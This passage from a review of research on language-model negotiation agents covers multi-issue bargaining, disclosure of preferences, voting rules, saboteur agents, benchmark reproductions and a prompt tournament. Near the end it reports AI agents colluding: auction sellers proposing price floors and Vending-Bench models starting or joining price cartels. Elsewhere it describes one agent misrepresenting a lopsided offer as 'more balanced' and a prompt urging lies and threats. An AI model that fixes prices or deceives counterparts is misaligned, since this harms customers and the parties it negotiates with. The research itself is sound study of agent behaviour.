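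If the same offer also cuts the trade-in allowance from $6,000 to $4,000, on a range of $10,000, the cut contributes +0.2 and the average rises to +0.033. The seller has made the same concession but asked for something in return. An agent that trades well should have a positive own gain whenever it concedes.

When an agent made a concession, its own gain on that turn was usually near zero or negative. When only one side had the list, that side tended to get the least for its concessions. Qwen's sellers moved towards what they thought the buyer wanted, while its buyers held back what they thought the seller wanted. DeepSeek-R1 accommodated the other side in both roles.

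The measures may understate how well the agents negotiated, for two reasons. Each calculation covers a single change of offer, so a concession that the other side reciprocates two messages later counts as unreciprocated. Conceding on a term that both sides care about also automatically lowers the conceding agent's own gain, as the price cut did in the example.

The final contracts support the same conclusion without relying on these measures. When the two sides wanted different options on terms such as the model, interior, warranty or service plan, the buyer got its choice in 63% to 91% of cases. Sellers could have charged for this, but those that gave way on the model or interior got about the same price, within $1,000, as those that did not. Price made up only 17% of the buyer's payoff on average, while the fixed-option terms that sellers were conceding made up more than half.

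Part of this generosity may come from the set-up. Each agent's reservation value was its payoff from the worst feasible contract, so almost any deal was acceptable, unlike for a real seller, who has costs and other customers. The prompt also told the agents that making a deal was important and that any deal above the reservation value was better than none. In the final round, it told them to accept any such offer. With reservation values this low, these instructions come close to telling the agents to accept anything.

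The sample prompt also describes an agent's own preferences only as critical, important or flexible. These labels let the agent tell that price matters more to it than colour, but not calculate how many thousand dollars a luxury interior is worth to it, which it would need to know to judge a close trade.

### A template that forces a trade

If agents know what the other side wants but fail to ask for anything in return, one remedy is to make them ask. Cosentino and colleagues added a template to the prompt at every turn. Before writing a message, an agent had to name a term it could give up with little loss, name a term it wanted in return, and combine them into one package of the form "I'll give them this if they give me that". Both agents used the template in two conditions, one with the preference lists and one without.

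The template did not bring deals closer to the frontier. With both agents informed, the average distance was 0.053 without it and 0.058 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. DeepSeek-R1's distance instead fell slightly, from 0.074 to 0.066. In both models the template moved the informed deals a little closer to the Nash solution and raised the seller's payoff by 0.023. These shifts could also be due to chance, though a larger experiment might show that they are real.

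One exchange shows how trades that are sensible individually can fail to build on each other. A buyer offered a 15% down payment in exchange for a $7,000 trade-in allowance. The seller offered to include the accessories, but only if the allowance went back to $5,000. Each message contained a complete trade, but the seller's reply reversed the allowance the buyer had asked for and did not address the down payment.

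Cosentino and colleagues also report that the template made informed agents fail more often, with no deal in 20% of trials compared with 13% without it. This seven-point difference may not be an effect of the template, because the failure rate differed by eight points between two runs of the same condition. Agents with no lists and no template reached no deal in 13% of trials in the first experiment and 5% in the second.

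When both agents had the lists, the rate was steadier, at 14% and 13%. But even with those two runs combined, chance could easily explain the difference from the 20% with the template. The rate among uninformed agents was 5% with or without the template, and among DeepSeek-R1's informed agents it rose only from 11% to 13% with the template. The experiment therefore gives much stronger support to the claim that the template fails to improve efficiency than to the claim that it causes impasses.

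### Anchoring on the opening offer

Cosentino and colleagues compared the final price in 123 agreed sales of a sedan with three possible predictors. The first price that either agent mentioned strongly predicted the final price, but the weights that the buyer and the seller each put on price hardly predicted it.

Negotiation researchers call this anchoring, the pull of an early number on later offers. *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (2024), which introduced the NegotiationArena set of bargaining games, had already reported it in GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two versions of Claude. When the two sides negotiate only price, an anchor just moves money from one to the other, but with ten terms it can also reduce the deal's total value. A seller that cares little about price should accept a low one and ask for the warranty and delivery terms it prefers, while a seller that cares a great deal about price should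 do the reverse. If the price stays near the first number mentioned, neither trade happens.

A correlation between the first and last numbers doesn't prove anchoring, because a good opening offer also ends up close to the final deal. In the supply-chain talks of *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, for example, the shop knew the level of demand, so a shop that opened with the right quantity had no reason to move far from it.

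Experiments that deliberately vary the opening are more convincing, but in most of them the agents negotiate only over price. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) had agents haggle over a camera with a starting price of either $550 or $520. The higher starting price led to a higher final price, and buyers paid less when they made the first offer.

Stronger reasoning may reduce the effect of anchoring. In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (2025), a seller's anchor raised the price that GPT-4o buyers paid, although these buyers were more satisfied than those without an anchor in 32 of 50 cases. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 got a lower price as the buyer than GPT-4o did in 35 of 50 cases. In a negotiation over an apartment, the GPT-4o buyer agreed to $2,400 after an opening demand of $2,850, while the o1 buyer settled at $1,950. However, both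 models in the car sale also write out their reasoning, as o1 does, and their prices still followed the opening offer.

### Rankings and exact values

In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) tested ten more recent models and varied how much detail each agent received about the other side. In their trading game, adapted from NegotiationArena, agent A starts with between two and six units of one resource and one unit of another. Agent B starts with the reverse. Each agent places a higher value on the resource that the other has more of. They have eight messages to agree on an exchange, and if they fail, both keep what they started with.

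The researchers built 90 such markets and ran every model against a copy of itself in each one at three levels of disclosure, with both agents always at the same level. At the lowest level, an agent knew only its own values. At the middle level, it also saw which resource the other agent preferred, and at the highest, it saw the other agent's exact value for each unit.

An example market built by these rules shows what the exact values add. A holds four units of X and one of Y, and B holds one of X and four of Y. Each unit of X is worth 40 points to A and 90 to B, and each unit of Y is worth 60 to A and 10 to B. If A trades its four units of X for B's four units of Y, A gains 80 points and B gains 320. Their combined gain of 400 is the most the pair can achieve.

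A ranking is enough for A to find this deal, which is the best joint one. If A knows only that B prefers X, it knows that swapping equal numbers of X and Y benefits them both, and that they both gain more the more units they swap. But it can't tell whether B would gain from an unequal exchange. With the exact values, A can also work out how far it can push B. For example, if A gave one unit of X for all four units of Y, B would still be 50 points better off. A's own gain would rise from 80 to 200, while their combined gain would fall to 250.

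Several of the strongest models pushed. The table gives the joint gain as a percentage of the maximum for four of the ten models. Each figure is an average over all 90 markets, with failures counted as zero.

| Model | Other side's ranking | Other side's exact values |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 97.2% | 88.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 68.9% | 79.0% |

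Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 also did worse with exact values, while Grok 4.3 did better. Whether exact values helped or hurt depended largely on how much a model still had to gain. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.1 almost always found the full swap from the ranking alone, so their deals had little room to improve and could easily get worse. Sonnet 5 and GPT-6 Luna had more to gain because they left over a quarter of the value unclaimed when they had only the ranking. For Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.3, exact values raised both agents' gains, regardless of which agent had more room to push the other.

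Erdogan and colleagues traced the losses by counting what they call extractive counter-offers, which increase the sender's gain but reduce both the other agent's gain and the total, compared with the offer they replace. In the 30 markets where B had more room to push, GPT-6 Sol's average rose from 0.63 per negotiation with rankings to 1.50 with exact values, and Claude Opus 5.5's rose from 0.63 to 1.13. With exact values, GPT-6 Sol's B agents gained an extra 11.1% of the maximum joint gain, while its A agents lost 22.5%. Exact values would therefore benefit a firm whose agent played B, but the two firms together would be worse off.

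Such counter-offers don't always reduce joint gains. GPT-6 Luna also made more of them with exact values, yet its joint gains rose, because a large trade can create more total value than a small one, even if the gains are split less fairly.

Exact values also let an agent check the other's claims. In one exchange between two copies of GPT-5.1, one agent called its counter-offer "more balanced", although the offer raised that agent's share of the gains from 26.7% to 93.3%. The other copy objected, and they settled on a more even deal.

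These results appear to contradict those of the car sale, where informed sellers gave value away. GPT-6 Sol and Opus 5.5 took it when they could. The newer models may be better negotiators, but the two experiments also differ in ways that would produce the same contrast even if the models were equally able. The list in the car sale was a ranking, which doesn't show how far an agent can push. The trading agents knew their own values in numbers, and their prompt told them to calculate each candidate trade. It also told them not to accept an offer merely because it left them better off, and that immediate agreement was not an objective. The car prompt, in contrast, urged agents to close a deal. Nobody has yet run the same models under both sets of instructions, which would show how much of the value the sellers gave away was due to the prompt.

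Another game, in which two agents haggle over the price of one item, gives a clearer case of an agent acting against its own reasoning. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept a loss-making price in 13 of 180 negotiations in which it did not know the other side's exact value. In 11 of the 13, it wrote in its reasoning that it should refuse. One buyer accepted a price of $55 for an item worth $41.40 to it, then wrote that the result was negative and that it should reject the offer. The answer format required the decision before the reasoning, so the model may have decided before doing the calculation. When Sonnet 5 knew both sides' values, it made no such mistakes.

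Erdogan and colleagues set all ten models to a low reasoning effort, and more thinking might change how they use exact values. Their margins of error cover differences between markets but not differences between repeated runs of the same market, which can be large, as the unexplained gap between two identical conditions in the car sale showed. The main pattern still held when different models negotiated with each other. Exact values lowered results by 9.6 percentage points for pairs of GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.7 Flash in markets where one side had more room to push, and raised them by 10.8 to 23.8 points for pairs of Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.3.

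### When exact values help and when they hurt

The trading game with two resources is unusually easy for agents that have only a ranking, because swapping everything is always the best joint deal. The researchers made the game harder by adding resources. With ten, some transfers reduce the total, and swapping everything achieves only 43% to 72% of the maximum. An agent then has to decide which resources to include, and a ranking helps much less with that.

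In these larger markets, exact values improved the agents' best offer for all ten models. They also raised the joint gain for nine of the ten and left GPT-6 Sol's almost unchanged. With two resources, exact values had lowered GPT-5.1's joint gain by 8.8 points, but with ten they raised it by 16.6 points, from 63.8% to 80.4%. The larger markets are variations on only six original ones, and adding resources also changed how much room each side had to bargain. Still, the consistency across models suggests that detailed disclosure becomes more useful as good packages become harder to find. Most commercial contracts are more like the ten-resource market than the two-resource one.

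Agents with enough time to talk can learn from each other much of what they would have learned from disclosure. In six of the two-resource markets, the researchers lengthened the talks from two messages to twelve. GPT-5.1's joint gain rose by 30.6 percentage points when the agents knew only their own values, but by 2.8 points when they knew everything. Eight of the ten models followed this pattern.

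The harm from exact values also depends on who receives them. In a further test with four models, a third copy of the model acted as a mediator instructed to maximise the total gain. It proposed one trade, which both agents could accept or refuse. With exact values, the mediator came close to the maximum, while agents bargaining directly did better with rankings than with exact values. With only rankings or less, the mediator did worse than direct talks because it had to propose a trade without asking the agents anything. The mediator differed from the agents in its goal and rules as well as its information, so the test can't isolate the effect of information. Still, the result suggests that a company could let a neutral system see both sides' exact values without showing them to the negotiators.

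The largest losses came from an auction in which nobody could revise an offer. Three buyers and three sellers simultaneously submit one price each for a single unit. The auction matches the highest bid with the lowest asking price, then the next highest with the next lowest, and each pair trades at the midpoint if the bid is at least as high as the asking price. Suppose a unit is worth 80 to the buyer and costs the seller 40. If each knows the other's figure, the seller may ask for 70 and the buyer may bid 50, each trying to take most of the 40 points available. The unit then goes unsold and both get nothing, whereas in a conversation either could have revised its offer.

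The joint gain fell for nine of the ten models when exact values replaced rankings. Claude Opus 5.5 realised 94.6% of the maximum with rankings but only 64.1% with exact values, and Grok 4.7 fell from 97.4% to 62.1%. The pairs that the auction formed could have realised over 99% of the possible gains, so poor matching was not the main problem. Sellers of every model asked for larger markups over cost when they knew the exact values, and the losses were largest where a wide gap between value and cost left the most room to ask for more.

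The haggling game, unlike the trading game and the main auction, shows what happens when only one side knows more, as in the car sale. The benefit of knowing more depended on who made the offer. With only two messages, one agent names a price and the other accepts or refuses. When the seller named the price, giving the exact values to the seller alone raised its average gain for all ten models, compared with talks in which both sides knew only that a profitable price existed. When the buyer named the price, the same information left the seller's gain unchanged or lower for nine of the ten models, because a seller that can only accept or refuse cannot use it.

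## Games with three or more parties and a vote

When two agents negotiate, either can refuse, so an agent that reads its payoff table correctly never has to accept less than its reservation value. With three parties, a voting rule decides whose consent a package needs. If two votes are enough, two parties can form a coalition and pass terms that leave the third worse off than no deal. If a package needs all three votes, one party holding out for more can block a deal that would have helped everyone. Whoever chooses which package goes to the vote can also keep a good one off the ballot.

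Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, describes a game that shows how these powers interact. Three groups each had a representative, and copies of the same language model filled all three roles, with instructions to earn as much as possible for the group they spoke for. Only the first representative, called the proposer, could choose a plan for the vote, and it could choose just one. If the vote failed, each group got a fallback payoff.

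| Plan | Proposer's group | Requesting group | Third group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested plan | 51 | 58 | 60 |
| Offered plan | 77 | 33 | 71 |
| Other compromise | 57 | 47 | 50 |
| Fallback | 41 | 42 | 42 |

Before the offer, the second representative publicly asked for the plan worth 51 points to the proposer's group, 58 to the second group and 60 to the third. The proposer instead offered the plan worth 77, 33 and 71. Under majority rule, the proposer and the third representative could have passed this plan and left the second group 9 points below its fallback. This game required unanimity, so when the second representative voted against the plan, every group got its fallback.

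The voting record would make the second representative look like the obstacle, although it had asked for a plan that all three had reason to accept. The proposer also hurt its own group, since the other compromise would have given that group 57 points, 16 more than the fallback, and left both other groups better off too.

### Six parties and a sports complex

Later studies of larger groups build on a benchmark that Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues presented in *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (2024). They adapted its main game from a classroom exercise in which a company wants to build a sports complex. Six parties, including a ministry, an environmental group and a labour union, have to settle five issues: the location, the environmental measures, the employment rules, the government grant and the compensation for neighbouring cities. Each issue has three to five options, which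 makes 720 possible packages.

Each party has a secret payoff table with a maximum of 100 points, and a threshold score. In the basic version, a party gets its threshold score if the talks fail. The company opens with its ideal package. The agents then speak in random order for 24 rounds, four turns each, and may support an earlier package or suggest a new one. After the last round, the company makes a final offer. The offer passes if it meets the thresholds of at least five parties, including the company and the ministry, which is paying for part of the project. Either of those two can block a deal alone, but any other party can be outvoted.

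The researchers count 55 packages that pass out of 720, but only 12 satisfy all six parties. Each of the other 43 gives one party less than it would get from no deal, so a group that looks for any passing package will usually find one of these.

In the main version, every agent had instructions to cooperate and to prefer any deal above its threshold to no deal. The table shows how often the final offer passed when one model played all six parties.

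| Model | Passed | Satisfied all six parties |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 81% | 33% |
| Llama-2 70b | 76% | 19% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 65% | 17% |
| Llama-3 70b | 60% | 21% |
| Llama-2 13b | 57% | 10% |
| Gemini Pro | 45% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 20% | 8% |

GPT-4 did far better than a random choice of package, which would pass about 8% of the time. But in 48% of its games, the deal passed while leaving one party below its threshold. Every deal that passed in Gemini Pro's games also left one party below its threshold. The headline success rate counts these outcomes the same as deals that benefit all six parties.

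The success rate also depended on which reasoning steps the prompt asked for before each message, ranging from 15% to 81% for GPT-4. GPT-4 did worst when the prompt asked for every step, including scoring earlier packages and drafting several candidates. Agents with those instructions tended to pick packages that scored well for themselves. The researchers tested most other models only with the prompt that had worked best for GPT-4, which may have biased the comparison in GPT-4's favor.

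A weak model harmed the group most when it played the company, which controlled the final offer. Success fell from 81% to 50% when GPT-3.5 played the company and GPT-4 played the other five roles. It fell to 62% when GPT-3.5 played the company's natural allies instead.

### One greedy or hostile party

Abdelnabi and colleagues then changed the instructions of one or more agents. A greedy agent was told to reach a deal but to get as many points from it as possible. A saboteur did better if the talks failed, and was told to isolate one party by pushing for packages that the party would oppose and others might support. The researchers named the victim in some games and let the saboteur choose in others. The other agents were not told that anyone had different instructions.

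Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*, repeated these experiments with two other models. The table gives the share of games in which the final offer passed, with the original GPT-4 results first.

| Who was greedy or hostile | GPT-4 | GPT-4o mini | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 81% | 55% | 85% |
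| One greedy party that wanted limits on the project | 57% | 80% | 95% |
| Two greedy allies of the company | 65% | 95% | 75% |
| Greedy company | 27% | 45% | 50% |
| Everyone greedy | 26% | 50% | 15% |
| Saboteur that picked its own victim | 63% | 90% | 85% |
| Saboteur with a named victim | 58% | 70% | 85% |

In the original results, every change lowered GPT-4's success rate. But each figure comes from only about 20 games, so chance could easily produce a gap of less than 30 percentage points. Only the drops when the company was greedy and when every party was greedy are clearly larger than that. Qwen2.5-72B's success rate also dropped in those two cases, but GPT-4o mini's did not. Games with GPT-4o mini ended in agreement much more often when there were two greedy allies or when a saboteur chose its own target. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues suggest that a greedy party other than the company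 may lead the rest to concede earlier or form broader coalitions, but they did not test this.

They nevertheless count the original claim about behaviour as confirmed, and it was confirmed for individual scores. In both studies, a greedy agent kept a higher score for itself, and a named victim did worse than when the saboteur chose its victim freely. But the claim that a single greedy or hostile party makes the whole group fail has good support only when that party is the company.

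Coalitions appeared most clearly in the games where the saboteur was assigned a victim. Abdelnabi and colleagues found that the saboteur was more successful when its preferences matched those of the company and the ministry, the two parties with a veto. Such a coalition could lower the victim's score but could not outvote it, because a deal in these games had to meet the thresholds of all five parties other than the saboteur. When the saboteur chose its own victim, the cooperative agents often repeated the majority's position and ignored the saboteur's proposals.

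### A negotiation that one agent can win alone

The company's power comes from how the benchmark holds its vote. García, Hájková and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* that the agents never vote. A program checks the final offer against each party's threshold and records a yes or no. The other five agents can therefore influence the outcome only by persuading the company to make a different offer.

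García and colleagues tested how much this persuasion mattered by giving GPT-4o mini the company's role and the public description of the game, but no messages from anyone else, and asking for a final offer. The offer passed in nine out of ten games, compared with eight out of ten after a full negotiation among six agents. Ten games are too few to show that skipping the negotiation works better, but the negotiation added little.

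The background story explains most of this. An agent can guess that the Environmental League wants environmental improvements and that the neighbouring cities want generous compensation. Abdelnabi and colleagues found that GPT-4 could name 61% of the other parties' preferred options before anyone had spoken. A high score on the benchmark may therefore show that a model can guess a reasonable compromise from a description, but it is weak evidence that the model can learn what other parties want by talking to them.

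García and colleagues also argue that the group has almost nothing left to gain once the company has found a passing package. In the main game, they counted 77 passing packages, of which 62 lay on the Pareto frontier. But the parties' average score across those 77 packages ranged from 51.5 to 69.8, so the choice of package still greatly affected the total. In another of the benchmark's games, only 34 of 89 passing packages lay on the frontier, which leaves ample room to improve on the first acceptable deal.

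The gap between 77 passing packages and the original 55 comes from an error that García and colleagues report finding in the code. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues, who reproduced the figure of 55, found other faults. The scoring program lowered the company's threshold by 10 points in every game, although under the prompts the company earned those points only for a unanimous deal. If the company's final offer was unreadable, the program used the last readable one. Formatting mistakes also revealed agents' private notes to everyone, which mainly affected small models. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues do not think these faults invalidate the original results.

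They object more strongly to using the benchmark to rank models. In the main game, Mistral-Small reached a passing deal 80% of the time and GPT-4o mini 55%. In a different game from the same collection, Mistral-Small never reached one, while GPT-4o mini again did so 55% of the time. A developer could therefore make either model look better by choosing the game. The games are also less varied than they seem. All five concern construction projects, and so did ten new ones that the researchers generated with the benchmark's own prompt.

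A program without a language model did surprisingly well. It let each party in turn adjust the previous package, one randomly chosen issue at a time, until the package met that party's threshold. In the main game, the program produced a passing package 63% of the time and satisfied all six parties 47% of the time, compared with only 33% for GPT-4. Two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 did better than the program. Their final offers passed 90% and 95% of the time and satisfied all six parties 65% and 55% of the time, respectively. The main game is therefore close to solved by the benchmark's own standard, though that standard allows a package to pass even if it misses one party's threshold.

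### Majority rule and unanimity

Ali's experiments use binding votes, so they can show whether agents use their votes to protect themselves and whether the proposer anticipates this. They also fix every plan's payoffs in advance and show them to the agents, who choose between complete plans instead of assembling one from separate issues. This makes a good compromise much easier to find than in the sports-complex game.

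GPT-4.1 played 18 games with eight plans each, once under majority rule and once under unanimity. In six games, the same plan was best for everyone. In the other 12, the groups' interests conflicted, but exactly one plan was better than the fallback for all three groups. The proposer made an opening offer, and the other two representatives made counter-offers at the same time. The proposer then made its final offer in two separate continuations. In one it saw only which plans the others had named, and in the other it also saw their messages. The 12 conflict games thus produced 24 final votes under each rule.

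Under majority rule, 15 of the 24 final offers passed, and each left a group worse off than the fallback. Under unanimity, two passed, and both helped all three groups. Vetoes thus prevented the harmful deals, but the other 22 votes under unanimity ended in an impasse, which was worse for all three groups than a plan available on each menu. In the games where one plan was best for everyone, that plan always passed under both rules.

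The compromise failed because it was almost never put to a vote. Under unanimity, the two other representatives did not propose it in any of their 24 counter-offers, and the proposer offered it in only two of the 24 final votes. Under majority rule, none of the 15 plans that passed was the compromise. Letting the proposer read messages didn't measurably help either. Its concessions were 4.36 points smaller on average when it could read them, a difference that could be due to chance.

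Across all 18 games, unanimity reduced the share of votes that left a group below its fallback by 41.7 percentage points and raised the worst-off group's payoff by 5.11 points on average. A company or public body might therefore prefer unanimity if it wants to protect a party that others would sacrifice, but the rule does nothing to make the proposer look for a better plan.

Ali then tested whether the proposer would offer the compromise if it had help counting votes. Starting from the existing conversations, Ali showed the proposer how many groups each plan would benefit, reminded it how many votes it needed, and told it to assume that each group would vote for a gain and against a loss. In the 12 conflict games under unanimity, GPT-4.1 offered the compromise nine times with this help and once without it. Nobody voted on these new offers, so it is unknown whether they would have passed.

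### Showing the proposer who gains

Ali added the votes in two further experiments, switching to Qwen3-Next-80B and to games with four plans, like the one in the table at the start. The proposer's best plan helped two groups and hurt the third, two compromises helped all three, and the fourth was the fallback. The representative of the group that stood to lose made one public request for a plan. Two copies of the proposer then saw the same request and payoffs, and each made one offer under a unanimity rule.

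In the first experiment, one copy also saw how many groups each plan would benefit and a reminder that an offer needed three votes. Agreements that helped everyone rose from 1 to 37 in 60 games. This comparison could not separate the effect of the counts from that of the reminder, so Ali ran 60 new games in which both copies received the reminder and only one saw the counts. Agreements that helped everyone rose from 6 without the counts to 31 with them. In 26 games only the copy with the counts reached such an agreement, and in one game only the copy without them did. The increase was 41.7 percentage points, with a cautious 95% interval from 18.8 to 58.5.

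In the final experiment, the voters approved all 37 offers that helped everyone, although they never saw the counts. All 83 times an offer would have reduced a group's points, that group's representative voted no. In all 60 games, the representative at risk had also named a plan that would help everyone and asked for it. The remaining failures therefore came from the proposer's choice of offer.

Ali cautions against giving the proposer too much credit. Two of the four plans helped everyone, so a proposer choosing at random would put one of them to the vote in about 30 of 60 games. With the counts, Qwen did so in 31. A proposer that always offered the requested plan would have done so in all 60. Without the counts, Qwen did far worse than chance because it kept choosing the plan that benefited its own group most, even though that plan could not pass.

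The counts may also have worked as a simple cue, since a proposer could succeed by picking any plan marked with a three, without predicting any votes. Qwen's choices are compatible with this. When it saw the counts, it chose the requested plan 17 times and the compromise that gave its own group more 14 times. A proposer that expected every compromise to pass and wanted the most for its own group would have chosen the second every time.

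Ali tested the counts only with one model, known payoffs, one final offer and a unanimity rule. Under majority rule, the counts might do harm, because the proposer could use them to see which two groups it could satisfy at the expense of the third. Ali also designed each new experiment in response to earlier results, and did not correct the statistics for the whole series of tests.

### Failing to agree around a saboteur

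When parties take turns making offers, no single party decides which packages go to a vote. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, five parties have up to 15 rounds to agree. They propose packages in turn, the others vote, and the first package with four yes votes, including the proposer's own, becomes the agreement. One party is secretly a saboteur that wants the talks to fail. The other four are honest, but some have instructions to bargain hard and hold out for more than their reservation value.

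The researchers built every game so that at least one package met the reservation values of all four honest parties, who had enough votes to pass it without the saboteur. Any failure to agree was therefore a harmful impasse for them. The voting rule allowed only one party to vote no, so if the saboteur did, all four honest parties had to vote yes, and any one of them could block the deal.

In games with two hard bargainers, groups of Gemini-2.5-Flash agents agreed 47.0% of the time and groups of Grok-4.1-Fast agents 41.5%. Their agreements took more than 12 rounds on average. The instructions to hold out must have caused some of the failures, but they did not make failure inevitable, because DeepSeek-V4-Flash agents agreed in 94.5% of games with the same roles. Almost none of the DeepSeek agreements gave a party less than its reservation value.

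GPT-5.4-Mini agreed in 99.5% of games when it answered without reasoning first, but in about two thirds of those agreements a party accepted less than its reservation value. With reasoning, it agreed in 95.5% of games, and that share fell to 14.7%.

The researchers had the same parties play 20 games in a row to test whether agents could learn to work around the saboteur. After each game, agents scored how much they trusted each of the others and carried the scores into the next game. By the fifth game, Gemini and Grok agents gave the saboteur their lowest score in at least 82.5% of assessments. But when they received the scores without advice on how to use them, 47.0% to 64.5% of games still failed, and agreement was not clearly more common than in games without scores.

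The agents' private reasoning shows two ways in which they failed to use this knowledge. One agent trusted the proposer but rejected a package worth 77 points to it because it hoped for one worth 92. Another expected the distrusted saboteur to vote no and wrongly concluded that the package would fail however it voted itself, when the four honest votes were enough to pass it.

Advice on how to use the scores helped Grok but had much less effect on Gemini. With scores and advice, Grok's agreement rate was 9 to 23 percentage points higher than in games without scores, depending on the roles and the scoring method. To check that the advice was responsible, the researchers gave the scores Grok had formed without advice to agents that had the advice. In games with one hard bargainer, agreement was 16.5 to 30.5 points higher than with the scores alone. In games with two, the gain was 3.5 to 8.0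 points and could have been due to chance. The same advice with identical or random scores produced no clear gain over games without scores, so the agents also needed scores that indicated whom to distrust.

### Coalitions and collusion

In Ali's majority games, two groups passed plans at the expense of a third. They formed an excluding coalition but did not collude, because collusion is an agreement that its members conceal or that the rules forbid. In these games, the payoffs were known, the vote was open and the rule allowed two parties to outvote the third. Two suppliers competing for a contract would collude if they secretly agreed that one would offer poor delivery terms so that the other could win at a high price.

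The usual scores do not always distinguish an efficient agreement from a cartel. *Does the grand coalition form?* (2026), a theoretical study of how coalitions grow, notes that an agreement among all the agents may be both efficient for them and a cartel to everyone else. If the payoff tables cover only the suppliers, a cartel between them can score 100% on efficiency because the score leaves out the customers' losses. An experiment on collusion therefore needs a payoff for the people outside the agreement, or at least a rule against making it.

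Experiments on package bargaining have barely tested whether two agents would secretly conspire against a third. Even open coalitions have received little attention, as *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) points out, partly because many studies use only two or three agents. In the sports-complex game, every agent sees all the public messages and none has a private channel for arranging a secret deal. Abdelnabi and colleagues list private communication as future work. The saboteurs in their games and in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* conceal their aims, but they act on the experimenter's instructions and have no secret partner. Their results therefore show only how a group copes with an opponent that hides its aims.

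Most of the direct evidence concerns a single price. In *emergent price fixing by llm auction agents*, for example, sellers in a simulated auction proposed minimum asking prices to one another. One seller, run by DeepSeek R1, suggested a floor of $70 to protect profits.

Similar agreements occur in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by the AI testing company Andon Labs in which models run competing vending-machine businesses and try to make the most money. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was the only model to initiate price collusion when it competed with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The company's *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 also took part in price cartels, though less than earlier Claude models. The competitors agree on what to charge but do not trade concessions across several terms, as they would in package bargaining.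 The simulation can therefore show that models will fix prices, but not whether they would use a complicated contract to hide such an agreement.

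## Tournaments between agents with different instructions or strategies

In most of the experiments so far, the researchers wrote the agents' instructions themselves. In a tournament, many people submit instructions or strategies, and the organisers run the resulting agents against one another. The usual format is a round-robin, in which every agent negotiates with every other.

A round-robin reveals weaknesses that don't show up in mirror-play. An agent that gives in to any firm demand will lose most of the surplus to the opponents that make one. An agent that never gives in does well against opponents that concede easily but reaches no deal with those as stubborn as itself. *PieArena*'s cross-play ranking uses such pairings to compare models, but a tournament can also keep the model fixed and compare prompts.

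### A competition between prompts

Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) held a competition of this second kind in February 2025 and reported it in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, which was published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026. The 278 entrants came from more than 40 countries and ranged from students to professional negotiators. They wrote prompts for 451 agents, which took part in 180,098 negotiations. Every agent ran on the same OpenAI model with the same settings, so differences in skill came from the prompts.

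The entrants first practised on the sale of a used lamp. Their agents then negotiated the price of a table in a preliminary round. After seeing the results, the entrants had five days to revise their prompts. The organisers added a multi-issue practice negotiation between a landlord and a tenant, but warned against tailoring prompts to the details. In the final round, each agent met every other agent twice in each of three negotiations, over a rental contract, an employment contract and the price of a chair.

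Vaccaro and colleagues measured the value each agent claimed, the value the pair created, the number of turns they took and how satisfied the other side was. The agents supplied the satisfaction ratings themselves. In a separate check, ratings of this kind correlated at 0.58 with people's ratings, so they are a rough guide to how a person would have felt.

The researchers had GPT-4.5 score each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth and for dominance. Warmth meant friendliness, empathy and an understanding of the other side's needs, while dominance meant firmness and pressing one's own interests. A prompt could score high on both. The scores describe an agent's instructions, not its behaviour. One of the researchers independently rated some of the prompts to validate the scores.

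### How warm agents came out ahead

An earlier version of the paper, based on about 120,000 negotiations, gives the effects in points. The table shows what its regressions predict for multi-issue negotiations when one score rises from 0 to 100 and the other stays the same. An asterisk marks an effect that could easily be due to chance.

| Outcome in multi-issue talks | Agent scoring 0 on both | Effect of warmth | Effect of dominance |
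|---|---|---|---|
| Deals reached | 57% | +16 percentage points | +1 percentage point* |
| Agent's own points, all talks | 1,199 | +259 | +29* |
| Agent's own points, agreed deals | 1,804 | −61 | +41 |
| Joint points, all talks | 2,878 | +547 | +32* |
| Joint points, agreed deals | 4,296 | +1* | −11 |
| Other side's satisfaction, all talks | 4.2 | +0.6 | +0.04* |
| Other side's satisfaction, agreed deals | 5.6 | +0.01* | 0.00* |

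The figures for an agent's own points use half as many observations as the figures for joint points, probably because they cover only one side of each negotiation. This would explain why they are well below half of the joint total.

Warm agents did better because they had fewer impasses. Across all negotiations, the warmest agents created 547 more joint points than the coldest, but when they reached a deal, the difference was one point. They also earned slightly less for themselves per deal, but their higher deal rate more than made up for it. Opponents were more satisfied with warm agents mainly because those negotiations were more likely to end in a deal. Among opponents who got a deal, the agent's warmth made almost no difference to their ratings.

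The results from all 180,098 negotiations confirm this account. Warm agents reached more deals in both the multi-issue and the price negotiations, but earned fewer points per deal in the multi-issue ones. Dominant agents earned more per deal in both types. In the price negotiations, they also claimed more value across all talks, including those that ended without a deal.

These differences are large when averaged over hundreds of opponents, but they predict little about any single negotiation. In the earlier analysis, the two scores together explained less than 1% of the variation in points or satisfaction.

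The competition also provides little evidence about which prompts help agents find trades, because the joint total in agreed multi-issue deals was typically within about 90 points (2%) of the average. Either almost every pair that agreed found the best trade available, or almost every pair settled on a similar compromise. The agents differed mainly in how often they agreed and how they divided the points.

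### Ruthless, friendly and well-prepared entries

One entry, "The Art of the Deal", had instructions to win at any cost. Its prompt recommended extreme demands, lies, personal attacks and threats to leave, and it scored 0 for warmth and 100 for dominance. According to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), opponents routinely walked away from it, so it had trouble both creating and claiming value.

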